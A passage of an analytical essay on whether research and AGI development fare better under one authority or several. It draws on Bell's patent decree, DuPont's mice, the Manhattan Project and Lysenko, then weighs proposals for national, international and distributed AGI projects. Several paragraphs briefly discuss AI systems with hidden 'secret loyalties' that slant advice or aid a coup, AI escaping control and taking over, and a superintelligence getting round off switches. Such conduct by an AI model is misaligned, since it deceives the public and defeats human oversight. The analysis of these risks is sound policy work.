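China was also inventive under unified rule. Under the Song dynasty (960–1279), craftsmen developed movable type, armies used gunpowder weapons, sailors steered by magnetic compass and the government issued paper money. Jones himself wrote that China came "within a hair's breadth of industrializing in the fourteenth century". But the Song faced powerful northern states throughout, and lost northern China to them in 1127, so their inventions might count as evidence for competition as well as for unity. China's most famous period of philosophical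 variety, which produced Confucianism and Daoism, also came while several states were competing, before the first emperor united them in 221 BC.

Historians have many other explanations for Europe's lead, including later marriage, better-trained workers, higher status for inventors, and access to coal and colonies. Division alone can't explain the timing, because Europe had been divided for more than a thousand years before it industrialised. Mokyr stresses that European thinkers also belonged to a community that exchanged letters and books across borders. If he is right, Europe resembled Derex and Boyd's partly connected groups, in which people worked apart but could still learn from one another. With only two continents to compare, no one can tell how much each factor mattered.

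### When one company had to share its patents

Historians studying a single country can sometimes find a date when one owner lost control of some research while other research continued as before. This allows a much better comparison than the one between China and Europe.

In the early 1950s, the Bell System controlled 98% of the facilities for long-distance calls in the United States, and its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, made over 90% of the country's telecommunications equipment. The government had sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from Bell, alleging that Bell shut out rival manufacturers. Bell was important to national defence, and after lobbying by the Department of Defense, the 1956 settlement left the company whole. Instead, Bell had to license all its existing patents free of charge and stay out of other industries. The licensing requirement covered 7,820 patents,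 or 1.3% of all those in force in the United States.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, counted the patents that cited Bell's patents to measure how many later inventions built on them. They compared these counts with citations to closely matched patents that Bell did not own, a method called difference in differences. If citations to Bell's patents had risen from 100 to 130 while citations to the matched patents rose from 100 to 110, the method would attribute 20 of the extra 30 citations to the decree. It assumes that, without the decree, citations to both groups would have changed in the same way.

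In an earlier working paper, Watzinger and colleagues (2017) estimated that citations from other companies rose by 17% over five years, or about 1,000 citations. Most of the increase came from start-ups and individual inventors, whose citations rose by 32%, compared with about 6% for large, old companies. This suggests that the patents had mainly held back newcomers, who find it harder to negotiate licences. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, considered the lawsuit one of the most important events in the growth of the commercial semiconductor industry.

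The lawsuit was about telecommunications, but the lasting gains all came in other fields. Anyone could now use Bell's telephone patents, but Bell's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones, so a newcomer with a better telephone might have no one to sell it to. A single AI developer that had to publish its methods might keep out rivals in the same way if it also controlled the computing power or the customers.

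The decree's effects are harder to interpret because newcomers in electronics both gained access to Bell's patents and knew that Bell could not enter their markets. Citations are also only a rough measure of invention, since a patent can cite another that contributed little to it.

The study also doesn't show that monopolies invent little. Bell Labs, the company's research arm, produced the transistor, the solar cell and information theory, and it employed about 1% of all American scientists and engineers. Its founders had chosen to support very broad research because no one knew which science would help with telephones. But an official investigation in 1934 found that Bell used only 4,225 of the 9,255 patents it owned or controlled. Some of the others were no doubt worthless, but the response to the decree shows that outsiders could do more with Bell's inventions than Bell was doing.

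### Mice and new lines of research

Patent citations show how much research followed, but not how varied it was. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) studied variety directly, in research with two kinds of genetically engineered mice. Onco mice are prone to cancer, and in Cre-lox mice researchers can switch off a gene in chosen tissues. The chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on both and placed strict conditions on academics who wanted the mice, including claims on any later discoveries.

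In the late 1990s, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, persuaded DuPont to sign agreements dropping most of these conditions. Academics got free licences, and a non-profit laboratory began to distribute the mice. In a working paper, Murray and colleagues (2009) linked each type of mouse to the article that first described it and tracked who cited that article. The agreements covered the mice in about a tenth of the more than 2,000 articles. The rest described mice that came from other techniques or from natural mutations. Mouse researchers had not expected the agreements, so they could not have changed their plans in advance. Citations to the articles on the other mice indicate what would probably have happened without the agreements.

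Research on the newly available mice increased significantly. Most of the additional citations came from scientists or institutions that had not used that mouse before. The citing articles appeared in a wider range of journals and had many more keywords not previously linked to the mouse, which suggests that people were asking new questions. Cre-lox mice, which had been very hard to get, gained citations mainly in basic research, while Onco mice, which had been available but awkward to use commercially, gained them mainly in applied research. The 2016 article also found no fall in the creation of new mice, although defenders of strict patents might have expected one.

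These results support the claim that control by one owner can reduce variety in research, even if the owner never tells anyone what to study. DuPont only made the mice expensive and legally risky to use, which discouraged researchers who would have done something unusual with them. But journals and keywords do not measure the quality of the new research. Widening access to the mice also required a powerful public body, just as widening access to Bell's patents required a government lawsuit. A central authority can therefore increase variety by preventing a smaller controller from restricting it.

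Murray and colleagues draw on a model of when a manager should direct research and when researchers should choose for themselves. For example, a project might have three stages, each with a 50% chance of success, and be worth 100 if all three are completed. Each researcher costs 1. Left alone, 60% of researchers would take the practical approach, and the others would follow their own interests and make no progress on the project. A manager can order everyone to take the practical approach but has to pay each researcher 4 more, because people dislike losing the choice.

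At the last stage, giving researchers orders brings in 45 on average and leaving them free brings in 29. At the first stage, success is worth much less because two uncertain stages remain, and freedom brings in 4.25 on average compared with 3.75 for orders. The advantage of freedom would be larger if some of the researchers who turned to other work started valuable new projects. On this model, central direction suits research close to a known goal, as the effort to build an atomic bomb was by 1942.

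### The Manhattan Project

Some present-day plans for AI are modelled on the Manhattan Project, through which the United States built the first atomic bombs. The project's leaders had to begin before they knew what they needed. Isegoria's *Nothing would be more fatal to success than to try to arrive* reproduces a passage from the memoirs of General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, in which he recalls asking how much material a bomb would require and concluding that nobody could yet give him a precise answer. That uncertainty lasted until shortly before the first test in July 1945.

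In the Manhattan Project, one authority paid for many approaches. Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called "best practices" for management* (2020) quotes the management scholars Sylvain Lenfle and Christoph Loch, who say the project pursued three ways of producing uranium for a bomb, two of producing plutonium, and four bomb designs. The leaders also closed approaches. Groves describes trying to reduce the number of methods for cooling a reactor when scientists were studying four (helium, air, water and heavy water).

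The Manhattan Project benefited in 1944 from having worked on several bomb designs. Scientists discovered that "Thin Man", a gun design that would fire one piece of plutonium into another, would not work. A team was already studying a design that used explosives to squeeze the plutonium from all sides, and the project's laboratory switched most of its effort to that. Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project* describes how the project still used the simpler gun design, but with uranium, in the Little Boy bomb.

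The uranium work benefited from unplanned variety. No single method enriched uranium well enough or fast enough on its own. Lenfle and Loch describe a breakthrough late in the project, when it found that another method, thermal diffusion, could enrich uranium slightly and so give the other methods a better starting material. The leaders of the bomb programme had earlier passed over thermal diffusion, and the Navy, which they did not control, had then developed it separately.

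The Manhattan Project depended on scientists who had fled fascist or Nazi rule in Europe, including Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Hans Bethe. If one government had controlled both Europe and America, they could not have escaped it by moving to America.

American leaders hurried because they feared a German bomb. In an October 1941 letter quoted by the Nuclear Museum (2014), the physicist Ernest Lawrence argued that it would be no calamity if uranium proved useless in war, but that it could be "a tragic disaster" if it proved to be a powerful weapon and another country found out first.

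Germany's bomb programme was much weaker than the Americans believed. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) observes that Germany was little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning, and that Allied fears lasted until an intelligence mission in 1944. Popp, de Klerk and Reed conclude in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* that a uranium bomb was technically and economically out of Germany's reach. Fear of a German bomb was still enough to make the American project work fast. The project continued after that fear passed and produced the bombs that the United States dropped on Japan.

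### Soviet genetics under Lysenko

In the Soviet Union, one authority shut down the entire field of genetics. Soviet geneticists were among the best in the world in the 1920s. Their leader, Nikolai Vavilov, collected seeds from about 50 countries to breed better crops. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist, promised faster results. He claimed that chilling seeds before sowing would greatly increase harvests and that plants could pass on the changes to their offspring. In 1929, experts called the technique promising but advised thorough tests. In 1931, the government ordered farms to adopt it without waiting for those tests.

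*Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) reports that by 1935, Lysenko's agricultural technique had turned out to be very laborious and sometimes harmful. Lysenko blamed enemies for the failure, which appealed to Stalin, who was already looking for enemies. Between 1936 and 1938, the Soviet authorities shot 12 of the 52 members of the national academy of agricultural sciences. They arrested the geneticist Vavilov in 1940, and he starved to death in prison in 1943.

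Other geneticists continued to teach and to criticise Lysenko until August 1948, when he presented his doctrine to a meeting of the academy. Stalin had read Lysenko's speech beforehand. Only 8 of the 56 speakers defended genetics. At the end, Lysenko announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report, and three of the eight immediately recanted. Universities dismissed 127 teachers that autumn, including 66 professors, and several thousand people eventually lost their jobs or rank. Officials destroyed textbooks and laboratory stocks of mutant organisms.

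Lysenko kept his position by making new promises. He told Stalin that a wheat with branching ears would yield 15,000 kilograms per hectare, about twenty times the ordinary harvest of 700 to 800. The wheat never produced that yield, yet Lysenko kept considerable influence under Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev. Genetics returned fully to Soviet teaching and research only after Khrushchev was removed from power in 1964.

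Soviet physics fared differently under the same dictator, so it is a better comparison than American physics. Party officials planned a similar meeting to condemn quantum theory and relativity. According to Borinskaya and colleagues, only the military importance of nuclear research prevented it. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949.

### Why one centre kept its options open

The people in charge of the two projects differed in how much they cared about the method. Groves wanted a bomb and had no reason to prefer one way of enriching uranium over another. Stalin wanted larger harvests, but he also wanted a particular theory to be true. He believed that organisms inherit changes their parents acquire, which suited his plans to transform nature and people. A clear goal therefore protects a variety of methods only if the authority will accept whichever one achieves it.

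Lysenko's failures were also easier to hide than those of a bomb project. A failed bomb test is obvious, so a ruler who dismisses the competent physicists will soon see the effect. Harvests depend on the weather and farms can report false figures, so a bad year never proves that a method is useless. Careful trials could still have settled the question if people had been able to run them and report the results safely, but Lysenko rejected statistics, and people who reported poor results were in danger.

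Foreign geneticists did less to correct Soviet biology than to keep genetics alive until it could return. They never stopped working, and the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953 made Lysenko's ideas look absurd even to people outside biology. But during the Cold War, agreeing with foreigners made a Soviet scientist look disloyal, so the international consensus partly worked against Soviet geneticists. When Soviet universities could teach genetics again, they could learn from the work done abroad.

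Some variety also survived inside the country because the centre's control was incomplete. The plant breeder Pavel Luk'ianenko used genetic methods to develop wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease, but told the 1948 meeting that he had followed the official doctrine. From 1956, physics institutes housed genetics laboratories. These institutes belonged to the same state, but it needed their physicists too much to interfere.

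Diversified actors can also neglect a good idea for a long time. Ulcer researchers largely ignored bacteria for about three decades, longer than the official Soviet ban on genetics lasted. But the few ulcer researchers who dissented did not risk prison, and they had to convince only other scientists rather than a dictator.

The Manhattan Project and Lysenko's campaign are famous because they were extreme, so they cannot show how often central control of research succeeds. To estimate that fairly, researchers would need a list of centrally controlled projects chosen without knowing how they ended, including the many that produced nothing memorable. They would also have to count different kinds of success, since the Manhattan Project achieved its goal but people still disagree about whether the world is better for it.

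### Where the analogies break

None of these controllers ruled the world, partly because of distance. In the invented example above, two states could defend the continent more cheaply than one empire because armies grew weaker far from the capital. If power did not fade with distance (β = 0), the empire could protect both ends with an army of 1 at a cost of 1, while two states would pay 2 in total. AI systems that can act anywhere through computer networks, or direct weapons from far away, would bring β closer to 0 and remove one of the main obstacles to a single authority.

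Past rulers also depended on experts they could not replace. In 1955, more than 300 Soviet scientists, including the heads of the nuclear and space programmes, signed a letter demanding an end to Lysenko's control of biology, and he lost the presidency of the agricultural academy. A ruler with thousands of copies of an obedient AI physicist could have ignored the letter. Such a ruler could also have used AI to check every breeder's notebooks, and Luk'ianenko would have found it much harder to hide his methods.

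Centralised rule has not lasted in the past. Stalin died, his successor lost power, and every Chinese dynasty eventually fell. This history may support Helbing's view that coercive control would not work for long, but only for rulers who age and who need soldiers and officials to obey them, two limits that advanced AI could remove.

Some of the differences favour a single authority. Knowledge stored in computers can outlast a disaster that kills many of the people who understand it, if the computers and enough of their users survive. The losses that Ko and colleagues suspect held China back would then be less likely, and a divided world would have less of an advantage. Division might also do much more harm than it did in the past. Europe's states could fight for centuries and still recover, because none had a weapon that could kill everyone.

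## Assessments of plans for one project or several

Analysts have also assessed specific plans for building AGI under one body or several. Their conclusions are expert judgements, because nobody has carried out any of these plans and measured the result. Most of the assessments focus on AGI as the stage before superintelligence.

### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares the two options for the United States and its allies. In a version posted on a discussion forum, Forethought explains that centralising would mean merging all existing projects or shutting down all but the leader.

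A single project would remove most of the racing between Western companies, but Forethought expects the benefit to be smaller than it looks. Teams inside one project could still race one another, and regulation could slow separate companies. Competition can also improve safety, because rivals have a reason to look for faults in one another's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference. Customers may not care enough for this to work. In a later comment on the forum, a participant says they have become somewhat more inclined to think that companies will release AI systems with the wrong aims, and that people will complain but use them.

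The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Forethought reasons that a country with a longer lead has less need to hurry and can use some of that lead for safety work. Pooling all the American chips in one project might lengthen the lead. But bureaucracy and a loss of innovation could slow the project down, and China might respond by centralising its own work, trying harder to steal the American models or blockading Taiwan. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) takes the American lead to be about seven months. If pooling the chips added three months to that lead, bureaucracy removed two and a Chinese national project removed four, the lead would fall to four months, leaving the United States less time for safety work. Even a longer lead might not help if the government had justified the project as a way to beat China, because a pause would then be hard to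 defend politically.

A single project could also be either more or less secure than several. It would have fewer systems to protect and more help from the government, but it would be a more tempting target. Suppose spies had a 30% chance of stealing the model from a single project. If they had to divide their effort among three projects, they might have a 15% chance against each, and a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. The single project would be safer on these numbers, but not if it provoked a much larger effort that succeeded half the time.

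Forethought is more confident that one project would concentrate power. Without competitors, the project would have less reason to sell its best systems to everyone else, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose misconduct. It would also work more closely with the government, leaving fewer independent centres of power. These conditions would make it easier to hide "secret loyalties" in an AI system, meaning a bias towards the interests of its developers or another small group. Such a system might give the public subtly slanted advice or help the group carry out a coup.

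Forethought argues that concentrated power also reduces pluralism. If fewer actors have advanced AI, most people have less influence and less chance to flourish, and humanity is less likely to explore many different kinds of future. This argument most directly supports the critics of central control, but Forethought supports it with reasoning rather than data. It is strongest as a claim about access. A religious community that could buy a powerful system from any of five companies would have more freedom than one that needed a single project's permission. But if the five companies sold nearly identical systems, the community might still struggle to find one that suited its way of life.

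A single project could include safeguards, such as limits on political lobbying or a duty to let other companies sell its models. Forethought considers these weaker than competition because they would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A monopoly has no rivals to take its customers if it stops selling its best products, so it would lose nothing by dropping a safeguard unless someone could punish it.

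Overall, Forethought finds it very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad, but tentatively guesses that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. The guess depends partly on how likely AI systems are to escape human control and take over, a risk that Forethought puts below 10%. Suppose centralising reduced that risk by a tenth but raised the chance of a permanent dictatorship by two percentage points, and that the two outcomes were equally bad. If the risk of a takeover were 10%, centralising would reduce it by only one percentage point and do more harm than good. If the risk were 40%, centralising would reduce it by four points and be worth doing.

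Forethought also thinks that the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than the choice between them. A well-run single project could be much better than several badly regulated ones, and vice versa. Both arrangements need a competent American government, so a government that would manage one badly might manage the other badly too.

Some people consider this comparison pointless because they expect the industry to centralise anyway. One reason they give is the rising cost of training, but this may leave a few developers rather than only one. For example, if training a model cost $100 billion and the market was worth $250 billion, two projects could split the revenue and both profit, though three could not. Another worry is that AI systems will automate AI research and give the leader an unbeatable advantage. Forethought suggests preventing this by requiring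 the leader to sell rivals any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one.

### Whether more projects mean more disasters

The main objection to having several projects is that any one of them might cause a catastrophe. *AI risk model* (2016) argues that even if every project is careful, adding projects makes it more likely that at least one fails to contain its system. A commenter on the forum version of Forethought's comparison develops this with Bostrom's urn, treating each new AGI as another draw that might be disastrous. The commenter's objection does not depend on the projects racing each other. If each project independently had a 5% chance of building an AGI that turned against people, the risk would be 5% with one project and 23% with five.

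The argument assumes that one dangerous AGI could defeat several safe ones. The commenter thinks this is likely because people are easy to kill and threaten, and biological weapons seem easier to use than to defend against. In that case, a safe AGI completed three months before a dangerous one would provide little protection.

One of Forethought's researchers replies that "one good apple", a developer that worked out how to make AGI safe, might save the rest. It could share its method, or use its safe system to show that other systems were dangerous. It would also prove that safety was commercially possible, leaving other companies without an excuse. On this view, five projects of which two succeed would be better than a single project with a two in five chance of success.

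The disagreement is easier to see if every project has a 40% chance of building a safe AGI and their chances are independent.

| | One project | Five projects |
|---|---|---|
| One safe AGI is enough to protect everyone | 40% chance of a good outcome | 92% |
| One dangerous AGI is enough to ruin everything | 40% | 1% |

On these numbers, five projects are the better choice if there is more than about a 43% chance that one safe AGI is enough. If all five used the same safety method and it worked for either all of them or none, the chance of a good outcome would be 40% in every case, so the number of projects would make no difference, although racing and the concentration of power still would.

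The two sides might both be right at different times. Forethought's researcher expects that, for the next few years, one good developer will do more good than one bad developer does harm, but thinks this could reverse once AI can design weapons that threaten the whole world. If so, it would be best to have several projects at first and fewer later. That change would be difficult, because companies would by then be richer and more powerful, and each would want to be the one that survived.

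The commenter also doubts that governments can regulate several projects well without in effect centralising them, because officials who decide who may train which models, and how, are already making the central decisions. Forethought uses "centralised" more narrowly, to mean that only one project does pre-training. Five companies that needed a regulator's approval for every large training run would still be five projects under that definition. Even if the regulator controlled much of what they built, they would still have five sets of staff who could notice and report abuses, which matters for preventing a coup.

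### Who would set the aims

Proposals for a single project differ in who could object to its decisions. The last column of the table gives the most obvious way each protection might fail.

| Design | Who sets the aims | Who gets access | What protects dissent | What could remove that protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project | The American government | Whoever the government allows | Staff can object anonymously and halt training | A government determined to go faster |
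| International coalition | Member governments, by weighted vote | Members, and other countries that obey the rules | Votes, off switches and shared custody of the models | One member taking over the project |
| Joint project after an agreement to limit AI | The governments that signed | Whoever those governments choose | Governments can restrict the project or withdraw | The project becoming stronger than its members |
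| One builder of base models, many sellers | The builder for the base models, companies for their products | Customers of the companies | Customers can change company | The builder keeping its best models to itself |

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) gives the most detailed plan for a national project. She takes no position on whether the United States should centralise, and asks how to reduce the dangers if it does. Under her plan, any member of the technical staff could briefly stop a training run, as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line. Longer pauses would need more senior approval. Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could have someone else argue their case anonymously before a panel from outside their chain of command. A civilian board of technical experts would have to approve each stage of development by a large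 majority, and Congress would make the board's decisions binding.

A single project could use these rules without worrying that a less careful American company would overtake it. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious competitor was outpacing it.

The plan also protects some variety in research by giving each approach to AI safety its own team, because nobody knows which will work. But the teams would meet regularly to compare results and could merge if one approach looked especially promising. Players in Derex and Boyd's study abandoned useful paths of discovery because another path looked better. The project would do better to keep at least some teams apart until their approaches had been thoroughly tested.

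Dissent would have limits, because the board would judge whether a system was technically safe, while the wider government would decide how to use it. An engineer could stop a training run if they thought the model might escape, but would not have the same power if they thought the government planned to use it against political opponents. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the concentration of power for others to study, so her plan is better suited to preventing accidents than conformity.

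A national project could also alarm other countries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is in no state's interest, partly because rivals who expected the winner to dominate them might start a war to prevent it. They recommend cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence. Hastings-Woodhouse does allow for a change of course, since her project would include a separate team developing ways to check whether countries were obeying an agreement to limit AI.

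### An international coalition with a time limit

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a coalition of democracies. Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, several of which make essential parts or equipment for advanced chips. Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would agree not to train models above a certain size without the project's permission.

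This plan is modelled on Intelsat, an international organisation set up in the 1960s to run a global satellite communications system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends this model over the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN because AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses, whereas the Manhattan Project's purpose was military and CERN's is scientific.

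The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone, and the other founders would have 15% between them. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what limits to place on its values, would need two-thirds of the votes, which the founders together would just reach with 67%. The United States could block any major decision, and so could the other members if enough of them voted together. The summary of the plan also requires two-thirds of the founding countries to agree to major decisions, but the draft treaty leaves this requirement out. This omission is important because the requirement would stop the United States from passing a major decision with the support of later members against the wishes of most founders.

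Votes would mean little if one country had sole possession of the AI. The plan would therefore split the model files among the founders and give each of them an off switch for the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. Forethought admits that the Americans might refuse the off switches. Alternatively, each founder could own some of the chips and be able to destroy only its own. This would protect the founders less, because one with 2% of the chips could barely slow the project down.

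Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives one reason these voting rules matter. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project that built it might become a world government in practice, because it would decide whose instructions the system followed. Forethought therefore suggests fixing each country's share of the votes in advance. If votes were allocated by population, a country might gain control by creating enormous numbers of digital citizens. Giving every country one vote would give each of about 100 small countries at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States.

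Fixed shares could become unfair as populations changed, so Forethought wants them to be temporary. Under the draft treaty, members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. They would know much more by then and could ask the AI for advice. This would reduce the risk of locking in rules written by people who did not yet understand the technology.

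The time limit would be hard to enforce. A coalition that had become a world government might prefer to remain one, and no outside power could make it step down. The United States would also have little reason to bargain away its 52% unless the other members could still shut down the data centres or withhold their parts of the model. These controls would have to keep working until the deadline, possibly through several years of very rapid technological change, and a superintelligence loyal to one member might find a way around them.

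The plan would leave most of the world with little say. Non-member countries that followed the coalition's rules would receive some of the profits, the option to buy access to AI, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Forethought argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million voters adds far more moral diversity than going from a hundred million to eight billion. This is consistent with its estimate of the best number of powerholders, but that estimate assumes the powerholders are as varied as randomly chosen people. Nine rich democracies contain few people from many of the world's religious and political traditions, so adding other countries could bring in values that adding more voters from the same nine would not.

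Forethought offers these views tentatively, and has become more hesitant about them since writing them. It now thinks AI progress might speed up less dramatically than it had expected, and that ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI safe. Both possibilities weaken the case for a single project.

### After an agreement, or beside the market

A joint project might also follow an agreement to stop racing. Finke considers a treaty under which NATO members and China would limit the computing power used to train any AI system. One condition for relaxing the limit could be that the parties have created a cautious global project. Everyone else would remain under the original limit. With no serious competitors, the project could spend as much time on safety as its members wanted.

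Finke does not recommend this condition. The project would need a level of cooperation that may be unprecedented, and it could become powerful compared with any of the countries that created it. If the treaty required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the limits in force for everyone by refusing to join. Finke prefers a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out what has to be true before the limits can safely be relaxed. If the parties could not agree on its proposal, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it.

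Forethought suggests a hybrid design that would centralise only part of the work. One body might do all the pre-training and safety tests, then give many private companies access to models nearly as good as its best. The companies would adapt the models and compete to sell them. Customers would have a choice of suppliers, and there would be no Western race to train the largest model.

The hybrid could preserve a lot of variety in products, as pymetrics did when it trained separate screening models for different employers. But every product would inherit any blind spot in the base model, and no company could build a replacement without the central body's permission. The central body could also favour companies that shared its views.

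The hybrid makes less sense if most progress no longer comes from pre-training. Qian's figures suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic now use far more computing power for post-training. If companies could make a model much more capable after they received it, they could resume the race. The central body could prevent this by controlling post-training too, but then the companies would have much less freedom to differentiate their products.

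Forethought also describes the reverse arrangement, in which several companies train their own models but need a central body's approval to train a significantly more capable one. This would preserve independent research teams and different base models. But the body would have to judge systems it had not built, probably with fewer experts than the companies had. It would also need strict limits on its reasons for refusing approval, because if it could reject models for the political opinions they express as well as for their dangers, it would still control the companies' aims.

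### An economy of AI agents

All these plans assume that someone will build AGI as a single product. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that general intelligence might instead emerge from a network of less capable AI agents, which they call "patchwork AGI". For example, one agent could find company filings, another could extract the figures and a third could analyse the trends, together producing a financial report that none of them could have written alone. Businesses might prefer such networks because using the most powerful model for every task would waste money when a cheaper specialist is often good enough.

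If they are right, a government could centralise the largest training runs and still not control the most capable system. The arrival of AGI might also be hard to notice, because the network would improve gradually as agents found new ways to work together.

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, think such a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators could watch the transactions between agents, whereas the reasoning inside a large model is hard to inspect. Their proposed rules include permanent records of what agents do, deposits that agents lose if they behave badly, and automatic halts when activity becomes dangerous. One rule could reward variety by charging agents a high fee for adding information to a shared database if it mostly repeats what is already there, and a low fee if the information is new and verifiable.

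A network of agents would not necessarily be diverse. Tomašev and colleagues note that the agents might all be copies of one base model, which would help them cooperate but also give them the same weaknesses, so a single trick might work on all of them. Safer agents might cost more to run and lose business to less safe ones, so the market would need rules that made safety profitable.

Someone would also have to run the market. The proposal includes a central register of agents, certified overseers, and a power to pause nearly all activity. Whoever held these powers could exclude agents that served an unpopular group. If one body decided which agents were allowed to trade, it could control the market even if thousands of companies owned the agents. Tomašev and colleagues do suggest taxing excessive accumulations of computing power and recognise the need to balance centralised and decentralised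 oversight.

### Agreements between separate developers

Developers could also slow down without merging. Finke reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they would favour slower development, but were concerned about whether an international agreement was feasible. Their statements left developers free to choose their own methods and aims, but did not commit anyone to slowing down.

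The treaty Finke recommends would bind governments to a limit on computing power while leaving developers free to pursue different designs and values. AI would still improve through better data and methods. The limit might encourage variety, since companies could no longer get ahead just by training larger models. However, they might all copy whichever new method worked best.

Such a treaty would be fairly easy to leave, since any country could withdraw after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started building one. The right to withdraw would protect a government that came to think the treaty was doing harm, but it would also make the restraint less reliable. The United States, for example, left a treaty limiting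 missile defences in 2002. Finke assumes that the main penalty for breaking the agreement would be damage to a country's reputation.

Finke cites polls from the United States and Britain that make public support for limits on AI plausible, though there is little data from most other countries. Someone who wants slower progress might favour either a single project or several regulated ones, so support for limits does not settle who should be in charge.

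Forethought uses a survey about government to defend a coalition of democracies. Across 24 countries, 64% of respondents approved of government by the military or a strong leader, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project. This is some evidence that a worldwide vote would carry a greater risk of authoritarian rule, but people's views on governing their own country may not predict whom they would trust with superintelligence. Even 31% is a large minority, so a coalition of democracies would still need protection against leaders who wanted to stay in power.

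Experts may agree no more than the public does. Finke proposes asking AI researchers in the United States and China which risks they consider most serious and how they would address them, but expects many contradictory answers and no clear majority.
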